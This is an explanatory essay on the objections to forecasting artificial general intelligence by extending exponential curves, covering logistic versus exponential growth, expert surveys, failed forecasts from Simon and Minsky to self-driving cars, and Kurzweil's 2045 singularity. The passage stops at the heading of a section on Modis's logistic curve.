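# Objections to forecasting artificial general intelligence by extending exponential curves

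## Growth curves, AGI and the three objections to extrapolation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of tasks people can do. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, performs well only in the domain it was built or trained for. Authors differ on whether the range of tasks for AGI includes physical work such as surgery or wiring a house. A few define AGI by economic results instead. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists definitions that require $100 billion in profits or a world economy growing at 10%.

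Many forecasts of when AGI will arrive rely on extrapolation, which means extending a fitted curve beyond its data. The curve is usually exponential, so the quantity grows by a constant factor in each equal period. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Forecasters have drawn such lines for computing power per dollar, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and the length of task an AI can finish.

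Forecasting by extending exponential curves is older than computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction, and he later extended the law to thought. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that Adams expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### The standard forecast and where critics attack it

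The modern forecast has three steps: some quantity tied to AI has grown exponentially, it will keep growing that way, and AGI will arrive when it crosses a threshold, usually an estimate of human ability. *My AI Opinions*, a blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, makes this argument briefly. It defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which excludes physical work. It gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, and reads METR's graph of task lengths as an exponential that crosses human level toward the early end of that range.

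Critics object to different parts of this argument. Most often they dispute the second step, arguing that the curve will bend because nothing grows exponentially forever. Others point out that people have made forecasts of this kind since the 1950s and that the early ones failed. These critics don't need to find the faulty step, since a method with a bad record deserves distrust even before anyone knows what is wrong with it. A third group accepts the growth but argues that it is growth in narrow skill. On their view, a system could cross the threshold on the graph and still not be AGI, so the third step fails. Naam makes a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that charts of benchmark performance greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks an AI can accomplish.

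Answering one of these objections does not answer the others. For example, proof that training compute can keep growing for another decade would not show that more compute produces general ability.

### Why early data cannot separate the two curves

An exponentially growing quantity x follows

x = x0 e^(rt),

where x0 is its starting value and r its growth rate. Its doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r. The time it needs to reach a threshold is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go, so large errors about the threshold make small errors in the date. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, supply an example. They forecast the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo cut the task length that this milestone demands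 from three years of human work to one. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, and at Kokotajlo's estimated doubling time of four months the cut brings the date forward by only half a year or so. A wrong growth rate does far more damage, because it stretches every doubling that remains.

The rival to the exponential is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

h = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

Here K is the ceiling and t0 is the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and begins to flatten. Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 beside it, so h is very nearly K e^(r(t - t0)), a pure exponential. Dividing the logistic by that exponential gives 1 / (1 + e^(r(t - t0))), which equals 1 - h/K. The logistic therefore falls below the exponential it initially follows by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% below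 at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% below at half.

When a logistic curve has fallen 10% below the exponential it first followed, it is only 0.15 of a doubling time behind, or about eight weeks if the doubling time is one year. Yet it will reach its inflection point in a little over three more doubling times. The table compares an exponential curve with two logistic curves that initially follow it, with ceilings of 100 and 1,000.

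| Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 909 |

When the exponential stands at 10, the three curves lie within a tenth of one another, and modest measurement error hides the difference. A forecaster with a straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore cannot rule out a ceiling a few doublings ahead. A critic who fits an S-curve to the same points will get a ceiling, but its height is determined by noise in the data, and the critic is tempted to draw it just above the latest point. Any serious argument about where the curve bends needs outside evidence about chips, electricity, data or money.

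A bend in the curve also does not settle whether or when AGI arrives. Suppose the threshold for AGI is 80 and the ceiling is 100. The logistic crosses the threshold 2.3 doubling times later than the exponential would have. If the threshold is 200, the same logistic never reaches it, while the one with a ceiling of 1,000 reaches it a third of a doubling time late. A ceiling on one technology also may not limit its successors. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who dates the "singularity" to 2045, accepts that each technology levels off but holds that one with a steeper curve then takes over.

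### Later, not this century, or never

People who doubt these forecasts often combine claims of very different strength. The mildest is that AGI will come later than the curve implies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this claim in late 2025, after Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had moved his forecast to later dates. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and probably not this decade. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* sounds far more drastic, but it is also a claim about timing, and a reader could accept it entirely and still expect AGI in 2060.

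The claim that AGI will not come this century is much stronger. If ten doublings remain, the doubling time would have to average more than seven years from now until 2100, even as methods change. The claim that AGI will never come requires a ceiling below human level that holds for all technologies, including those nobody has thought of. Human brains are physical systems with general intelligence, so this claim depends on whether anything other than a brain could have it. Fisher and Severini identify the possibility of non-biological intelligence as one of the non-technical questions that divide believers in a transformative AGI from sceptics. Evidence about transistors has little bearing on that question.

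The believers' claims also vary in strength. Fisher and Severini distinguish believers who think the transformation is inevitable from those, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who think it is only likely. Bostrom made it conditional on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. A critic can refute the claim of inevitability by showing that the curve might bend, but to answer Bostrom, the critic has to show that it will probably bend, and soon enough to matter.

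The word "limit" is also ambiguous. Some limits are physical, such as the rule that a signal cannot travel faster than light or that a transistor cannot be smaller than an atom. Others are rising costs, which leave the next step possible but make it more expensive. If each step costs ten times as much as the one before, a developer who starts at $100 million reaches $100 billion after three steps and $1 trillion after four. The fourth step is physically possible, but few could afford it. In the formula, a physical limit fixes K permanently, while a cost limit changes K whenever prices fall or investors change their minds. Astral Codex Ten's reasons for later dates include a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 and the scarcity of training data near the top of the human range. Both could delay AGI by years without making it impossible.

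### Where forecasts of AGI stand

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, first published in January 2024) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, which is now old. The survey, conducted in October 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. The same question had produced a date of 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so the estimate moved only one year earlier over six years, then thirteen years earlier in little more than a year.

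That shift is more trustworthy than the date itself, which moves by decades with the wording of the question and is therefore a poor guide to the decade in which AGI will come. Researchers asked for the year matching a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those asked for the probability in a given year put them 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date became 2116, though an occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks.

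A 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers about methods rather than dates, and about 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Critics of extrapolation can fairly cite this figure against anyone who expects more compute alone to be enough. The figure does not show that AGI is far off, because developers also change their methods, and a respondent could expect a new approach within a few years.

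The most careful current figures come from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and experienced forecasters. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. The panel considered AGI in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, said 2047. AGI is defined here as a commercially available system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human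 labour, so a rise in cost could postpone AGI under this definition.

The condition "if it comes" matters because a forecaster who held exactly these median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, and would reach even odds only some time between 2050 and 2065. The question also asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than its arrival. An earlier criticism, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), concerned different questions, in which panellists estimated what share of their colleagues would choose each scenario and the institute reported the shares as probabilities. The AGI question asks for a probability directly, so that criticism does not apply to it.

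Other groups expect AGI much sooner. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2033 in early 2026, whereas in 2020 it was about fifty years away. The article should be read with some care, because it misstates the median of the 2023 researcher survey as 2040.

The earliest predicted dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland made a similar change. The group's dates changed little in August. Then on 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast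 that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Marcus's remark that even Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI this decade was out of date after about a year.

The November forecasts are open to doubt. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) projects superintelligence within a year by assuming that the acceleration compounds, but calls that extrapolation naive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a fully automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. Outsiders therefore cannot check the number behind much of the revision.

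Still, recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions with a million-dollar prize for each. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them that its AI agents had found, along with a computer-checked proof. Todd himself had forecast that models would score 97% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in 2030, and they had reached 94% by September 2026.

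The people with the earliest AGI dates do not necessarily understand the subject best. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, among forecasters who predicted a range of AI results for 2025, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. People who disagree by decades about AGI can agree about next year, much as an exponential and a logistic curve can nearly coincide while both are far below the logistic curve's ceiling.

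## Failed AI forecasts: Simon and Minsky, then self-driving cars

The best-known failed forecasts of AI date from the field's first years. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, presented joint work with the computer scientist Allen Newell in a banquet speech in Pittsburgh. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), makes four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. Simon added, without giving a date, that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

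### What came true, and when

Computers took forty years instead of ten to beat the world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that this required vastly more powerful computers.

It is harder to say when a computer first proved an important theorem, because Simon and Newell did not define "important". In October 1996 Bill McCune of Argonne National Laboratory set a program to work on the Robbins conjecture, a problem in Boolean algebra, and had a proof eight days later. A mailing-list post about the proof, *breakthrough in AI*, places the problem on the fringe between mathematics and logic. Colton (2007) had to work out what counts as a discovery in pure mathematics before assessing the prediction. The Millennium Prize problem that OpenAI's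 agents solved in September 2026 is clearly important, but the solution came 59 years after the deadline.

Simon scored the forecasts far more generously. In a magazine interview, *Herbert A. Simon* (Stewart, 1994), he said that everything except chess had happened within the ten years, apart from a possible quibble over "most" in the prediction that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. In fact, most never have. For the music prediction, Simon had played computer compositions to several professional musicians without identifying the pieces, and they had found them aesthetically interesting. This is a weak test because he picked the judges. On chess, Simon admitted he was wrong by a factor of four and now expected the title to take forty years in all, which proved exactly right three years later. In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*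 (Rapaport and Simon), he called the four predictions highly successful and said he would have made them again. Such disagreements are common with old forecasts, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that long-range forecasts are often too imprecise for anyone to judge.

Simon also wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. Writers often date this forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early AI forecasts in their original context, dates it to 1960. Either way, it is more than forty years overdue. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon left people the jobs that need face-to-face contact or flexible handling of rough surroundings. But Simon was applying comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party does what it is relatively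 best at. On that principle, people would keep some jobs even if machines could do everything, so Simon may still have meant the forecast literally.

In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" and machines would be capable in all but a few areas of intellect. If a generation is thirty years, the forecast was for 1997, and it was plainly wrong. The part about areas of intellect looks much more accurate in 2026, about thirty years after that date.

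An even bolder quotation attributed to Minsky is unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article, which also misnames Alan Turing as "Ronald Turing".

### Forecasts without a curve

Simon and Newell based their dates on the speed of research and on recent results, including a program that found proofs in logic, another that played fair checkers and a third that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. In 1958 they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be needed. But they had only an impression of rapid progress and no measured quantity to extrapolate.

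Simon and Minsky would have had reason to doubt their forecasts if they had measured progress. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reviewed the published record of chess programs and found that the program Newell and Simon wrote with a colleague had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960 and had not improved in five years. The only advance he could find in the nine years since a program first beat a weak player was that programs now played badly on a full board instead of a reduced one.

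Forecasts that extended a curve came later and were rare. Muehlhauser reports only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three projected the growth of computing power until it reached an estimate of the brain's. The failures of Simon and Minsky are thus evidence about expert impressions, and only indirectly about forecasts from trends. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded from their case studies that models generally do better than expert judgement.

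Forecasts based on curves have the same difficulty. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) describe forecasts they call "Moore's law hence AI", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. These forecasts assume that AI will follow from a known amount of further work. If AI also needs new ideas, the curve shows only when the hardware will be ready. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often gave no argument that new ideas were unnecessary.

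### The first-step fallacy and the Lighthill report

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, gave the name "first-step fallacy" to the assumption that an early success is the first step on a path to the goal. Dreyfus made the idea famous. Translation researchers solved a great many problems in the first year and felt that a working system was close, but they had solved the easiest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. By the mid-1960s five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on the work without getting good translations. Dreyfus found the same pattern in geometry. Herbert Gelernter's program proved some school theorems, and in 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen.

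Simon credited the mathematician Richard Bellman with the image of someone who tries to reach the moon by climbing a tree and can report progress all the way to the top. The image also applies to measured curves. A climber who recorded their height every minute would have an excellent trend line, and measuring more often would not reveal the problem, because height above the ground is the wrong thing to measure.

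Early success should raise confidence in a method somewhat, because a method that leads to the goal must produce successes along the way, while many methods that never reach it produce none. A critic who wants to show that a particular method will fall short has to say where its progress will stop. Dreyfus tried to do this by arguing that digital computers would lack three human abilities: using information at the fringe of awareness, separating the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity.

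Chess is probably the best illustration of the fallacy. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, early AI researchers believed that anyone who understood what great chess requires would also understand the core of human intellect. Deep Blue beat the world champion, later than predicted, but it could do nothing except play chess, so the belief that had made the prediction seem important was false.

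In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British government a similarly poor verdict on the field. He put much of the blame on the "combinatorial explosion", the way possibilities multiply with each step of a problem. In Simon's own figures for chess, 20 possible moves at each turn lead to 400 positions after two turns and 8,000 after three. A program that takes no shortcuts needs 20 times the computing power, or about 4.3 doublings, to look one turn further, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in how far ahead it can look. Histories cited by Muehlhauser attribute the government's decision to end support for AI research in all but two universities to Lighthill's report. The report's effect elsewhere is less clear, and one of those histories describes the decade from 1975 as a boom.

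### What the sceptics got wrong

Dreyfus was right about the chess programs of 1965, but he also argued that their limits would prove to be fundamental. He thought a program would have to either judge positions by fixed, crude definitions, and so play crudely, or define each consideration in terms of all the others, which would be circular. Simon enjoyed recalling that Dreyfus soon lost a game to a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Deep Blue later avoided the problem by examining so many positions that fixed evaluation rules were good enough. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked another argument of Dreyfus's, that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong, which robots have since learned to play.

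Chess players made the same mistake. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes the chess master David Levy, who dismissed the idea of an electronic world champion as science fiction in the early 1970s but was sure by 1979 that there would be one.

Dreyfus had put Go in the same class as chess, and after 1997 Go became the sceptics' new example. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that year that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat the best humans at the game. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote some of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take another ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016, 19 years after Hut's forecast and two years after Coulom's.

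Dreyfus made a larger error about language. He classed understanding and translating everyday language as wholly intractable for digital computers, which now do both. Muehlhauser still finds the 1965 critique impressive, arguing that by "digital computer" Dreyfus usually meant one running the hand-written rules of the time. I think this defends only half the claim, because Dreyfus also wrote that the machines needed for such tasks could not be digital computers.

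Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had come closer in 1961, when he suggested a machine in which no single component has a simple function and groups of components do the work together. This describes neural networks well, though today's networks run on ordinary digital chips. Dreyfus correctly predicted that one method would fail, but that gave little indication of how soon another would succeed.

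### How much the record of failure proves

Armstrong and Sotala's paper is the usual source for the claim that AI experts cannot forecast AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year of 50% probability if the forecaster gave one. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failed ones.

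The comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The column they had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so several people, Ray Kurzweil among them, appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong regrouped the data by type of forecaster:

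| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they differ. AGI researchers may be more optimistic because they know more, or because optimists choose to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* names this self-selection as a plausible source of bias, along with the greater chance that an optimistic prediction is published.

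The resemblance to failed predictions is also weak evidence. A forecast made in 1970 for the year 2050 could not have failed by 2012, so the failures in any such sample will mostly be forecasts with short horizons. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the predicted wait for AGI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, contrary to the joke that it is "always twenty years off".

Critics also tend to cite the failures they remember. Only five of the individual forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted came from the earliest AI scientists, and most early papers in the field did not discuss dates. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is more representative. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, or after 2022. Nearly three-quarters therefore avoided Simon's mistake of expecting them within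 20 years.

There is a further problem with counting failures. Every forecast of AGI that has come due has failed, but it could hardly be otherwise, since one success would have ended the argument. The unbroken run adds nothing to the fact that AGI has not arrived. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of what that fact is worth by itself. If something has not happened in n years, and a forecaster knows nothing else about its yearly chance, the probability that it happens in the next m years is

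m / (n + m + 1).

Applied to the 69 years since Simon's speech, the rule gives a probability of about 13% for the next ten years and 26% for the next 25. It ignores everything that has changed since 1957, so it is unsuitable as a forecast. But it shows that the record of failed forecasts can be a good reason to distrust a confident date without being a good reason to put the probability near zero.

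### Self-driving cars: failed or late?

The promises about self-driving cars are more recent and easier to check. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020.

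Google's project, renamed Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, three years after Brin's date. Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022. Tesla still had no driverless service in California in 2026. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* reports that Tesla's rides there operate under the kind of permit a limousine company holds.

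Waymo's service grew from 100,000 paid rides a week in 2024 (Ride AI, *Waymo Hits +100K Weekly Rides*) to 450,000 in December 2025 (McKanna, 2025, *Waymo Robotaxi Surges to 450,000 Weekly Paid Rides*) and more than half a million by November 2026 (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). Fortune also reports that, in Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo (2026) estimates that this prevented 841 such crashes. If both figures are right, Waymo's cars had roughly 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

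Unusual situations remain difficult for self-driving cars. Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Waymo temporarily suspended those rides in May 2026. That month it also recalled about 3,800 cars because some had driven onto flooded roads, the Miami Herald reported. On 11 November California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

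Brin's self-driving promise came true, but late and at first in only one place. Ford's and Musk's failed, and no car can yet drive everywhere a person can. An article in Communications of the ACM similarly asked whether Simon's "any work" prediction was wrong only in its timing. For anyone who has to plan, the length of the delay matters more than whether the forecast counts as failed. If today's forecasters are off by a factor of four, as Simon was, AGI that they expect in two years would take eight and still arrive in the mid-2030s.

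Self-driving cars performed well on average years before they could handle rare situations, and AGI may well develop the same way. But the analogy is weaker in other respects. A car has to be reliable on every trip before anyone lets it carry passengers, whereas a program that writes code is useful even if it often fails, because someone can check the result and run it again. Levermore (2023) compared AI progress with what experts had predicted in 2016 and judged that it had been faster than expected in text and coding and slower in robotics. Delays in driving are therefore weak evidence about AGI defined by knowledge work. They are much stronger evidence about AGI that includes physical work, since driving is then one of the tasks.

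Brin, Ford and Musk gave deadlines without extending a curve, but extending the curve of Waymo's ride count would also have produced a wrong forecast. Weekly rides nearly doubled in the eight months to December 2025. At that pace they would have passed a million by November 2026, in line with the company's target for the year, but the reported figure was about half that.

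## Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 and the S-curve objection

Unlike Simon, Minsky and the carmakers, Ray Kurzweil fitted a curve to make his forecast. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, on 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Even on a logarithmic scale, the line curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth.

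Kurzweil argues that every evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He calls this the "law of accelerating returns" and treats computing as one case of it.

### From a price curve to two dates

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, has an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), that turns the law into equations. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

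V = c1 W and dW/dt = c2 V

Together these give ordinary exponential growth, W = W0 e^(c1 c2 t). The second layer comes from money. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, as c3 e^(c4 t), and speeds up the accumulation of knowledge, then

dW/dt = c1 c2 c3 e^(c4 t) W,

and the solution has an exponential inside its exponent. The 2001 essay had a slip here: the exponent in its general formula grows only as the square of time, which is slower than a double exponential. The curve that Kurzweil actually fitted to the machines is a true double exponential:

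S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year - 1900)/100) - 11.00)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In the essay, Kurzweil estimates the human brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. In the book, he lowers this to 10^16 for reproducing what each brain region does, and estimates that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10^19. The curve reaches 10^16 in 2023 and is so steep that it reaches 10^19, a thousand times higher, less than nine years later.

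Kurzweil thought human-level AI would need software as well as hardware. He expected the software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain, helped by scanners that were also improving exponentially, and he therefore forecast human-level AI for 2029, a few years after the hardware. His idea of human level includes artistic ability, responding to emotion and moving through the physical world. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes his claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports a weaker claim for the same year, that a machine will pass a Turing test by convincing a judge in conversation that it is human.

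Kurzweil bases the 2045 date on a larger threshold. He estimates in the book that by the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, equal to ten billion human brains. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, each year's purchases will then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together, which he considers disruptive enough to call the singularity. His forecast does not require anything to become infinite in 2045. The book's appendix discusses equations that reach infinity at a finite date, such as dW/dt = W^2, but he doubts that they apply because matter and energy are finite.

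The dates are also less exact than they look. The appendix's curve reaches 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2049. It reaches 10^17 in 2026, but in AI Impacts' reconstruction, the argument starts from that level in the early 2030s.

### Where a 2026 chip falls on the curve

For 2026 the formula gives about 1.1 × 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip widely used for AI, performs roughly 2 × 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second and costs around $35,000, which works out to 5.7 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000 at current prices. Kurzweil uses dollars from about 2000, when $1,000 bought nearly twice as much, so adjusting for inflation raises the B200's figure to about 1.1 × 10^14.

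The chip is therefore about a thousand times below the curve, at the level Kurzweil expected around 2017. Four-bit arithmetic, which is good enough to run many AI models, is about four times faster and would shorten the nine-year lag by two years. Doubling or halving the assumed price changes the lag by about a year.

Kurzweil's curve stood at 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2000. Reaching the B200's level took about 15.4 doublings in 26 years, or one every 20 months. Computing per dollar kept growing exponentially, but the doubling time stopped shrinking, so the curve was no longer a double exponential. If doublings continue to take 20 months, $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second in about 2037, which is when Kurzweil expected the same amount to cost one cent.

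The price forecast clearly failed, but the failure does not weaken both dates equally. An AI company doesn't need a brain's worth of computing to cost only $1,000. On Kurzweil's higher estimate, ten B200s provide that much for about $350,000, and the large companies own hundreds of thousands of chips. The 2045 singularity depends much more on price, because it requires ten billion brains' worth of computing for $1,000. If computing per dollar doubles every 20 months, it would reach that level around 2090.

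### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves published the best-known reply, "The Singularity Isn't Near", in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They did not dispute the hardware curve. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI also needs software, which could come from understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three approaches were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

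They doubted the first because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance is harder than the last. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example: the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. Progress is also irregular. In passages reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves compare neuroscience with nuclear fusion and cancer research, where breakthroughs do not come on schedule. Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, since engineers with a perfect scan would still not know how the parts behave. Allen and Greaves also saw no sign that AI research, which aims to build intelligence from scratch, was improving exponentially.

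The brake can be written into Kurzweil's own equation. Let N be the resources that go into research, and let

dW/dt = c N W^a.

Kurzweil assumes that a = 1, so that knowledge makes further knowledge proportionally easier to gain. The complexity brake is the claim that a is less than 1. With constant resources, knowledge then grows only as a power of time, such as the square of time if a is one half. But if resources grow exponentially at a rate n, knowledge still grows exponentially, at the rate n/(1 - a). The growth rate stays constant instead of rising, which is roughly what happened to computing per dollar after 2000. Anyone who relies on the brake to rule out AGI therefore also has to argue that the supply of money, chips or researchers will stop growing.

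AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves had not given enough evidence to settle how fast the software would improve. They wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". But developers have since taken the third route, training large neural networks on text, while neuroscience remains far from explaining thought. The agents that solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 were built with very little use of any theory of the brain. It is still unclear whether such systems will become fully general, but understanding the brain first has proved much less necessary than Allen and Greaves believed.

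Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book and had cited only the essay. He argued that software improves exponentially too, citing a class of optimisation problems on which better algorithms had produced a 43,000-fold gain in fifteen years, far more than faster processors had. He also argued that the brain's basic design must be simpler than its wiring, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that AI could use the principles of that design without copying every connection. He had already made a related point in the 2001 essay, that most of a neuron's complexity serves to keep the cell alive.

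Kurzweil was right that AI need not copy the brain in detail, though he too had expected brain research to supply most of the answer. He came closer to what happened in a less prominent passage of the essay, where he suggested training massively parallel neural networks and having them read all of the world's literature. He expected computers to be able to read and understand it by the second decade of the century. This describes fairly well how language models are made, and his date was only a few years early.

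### Modis's logistic

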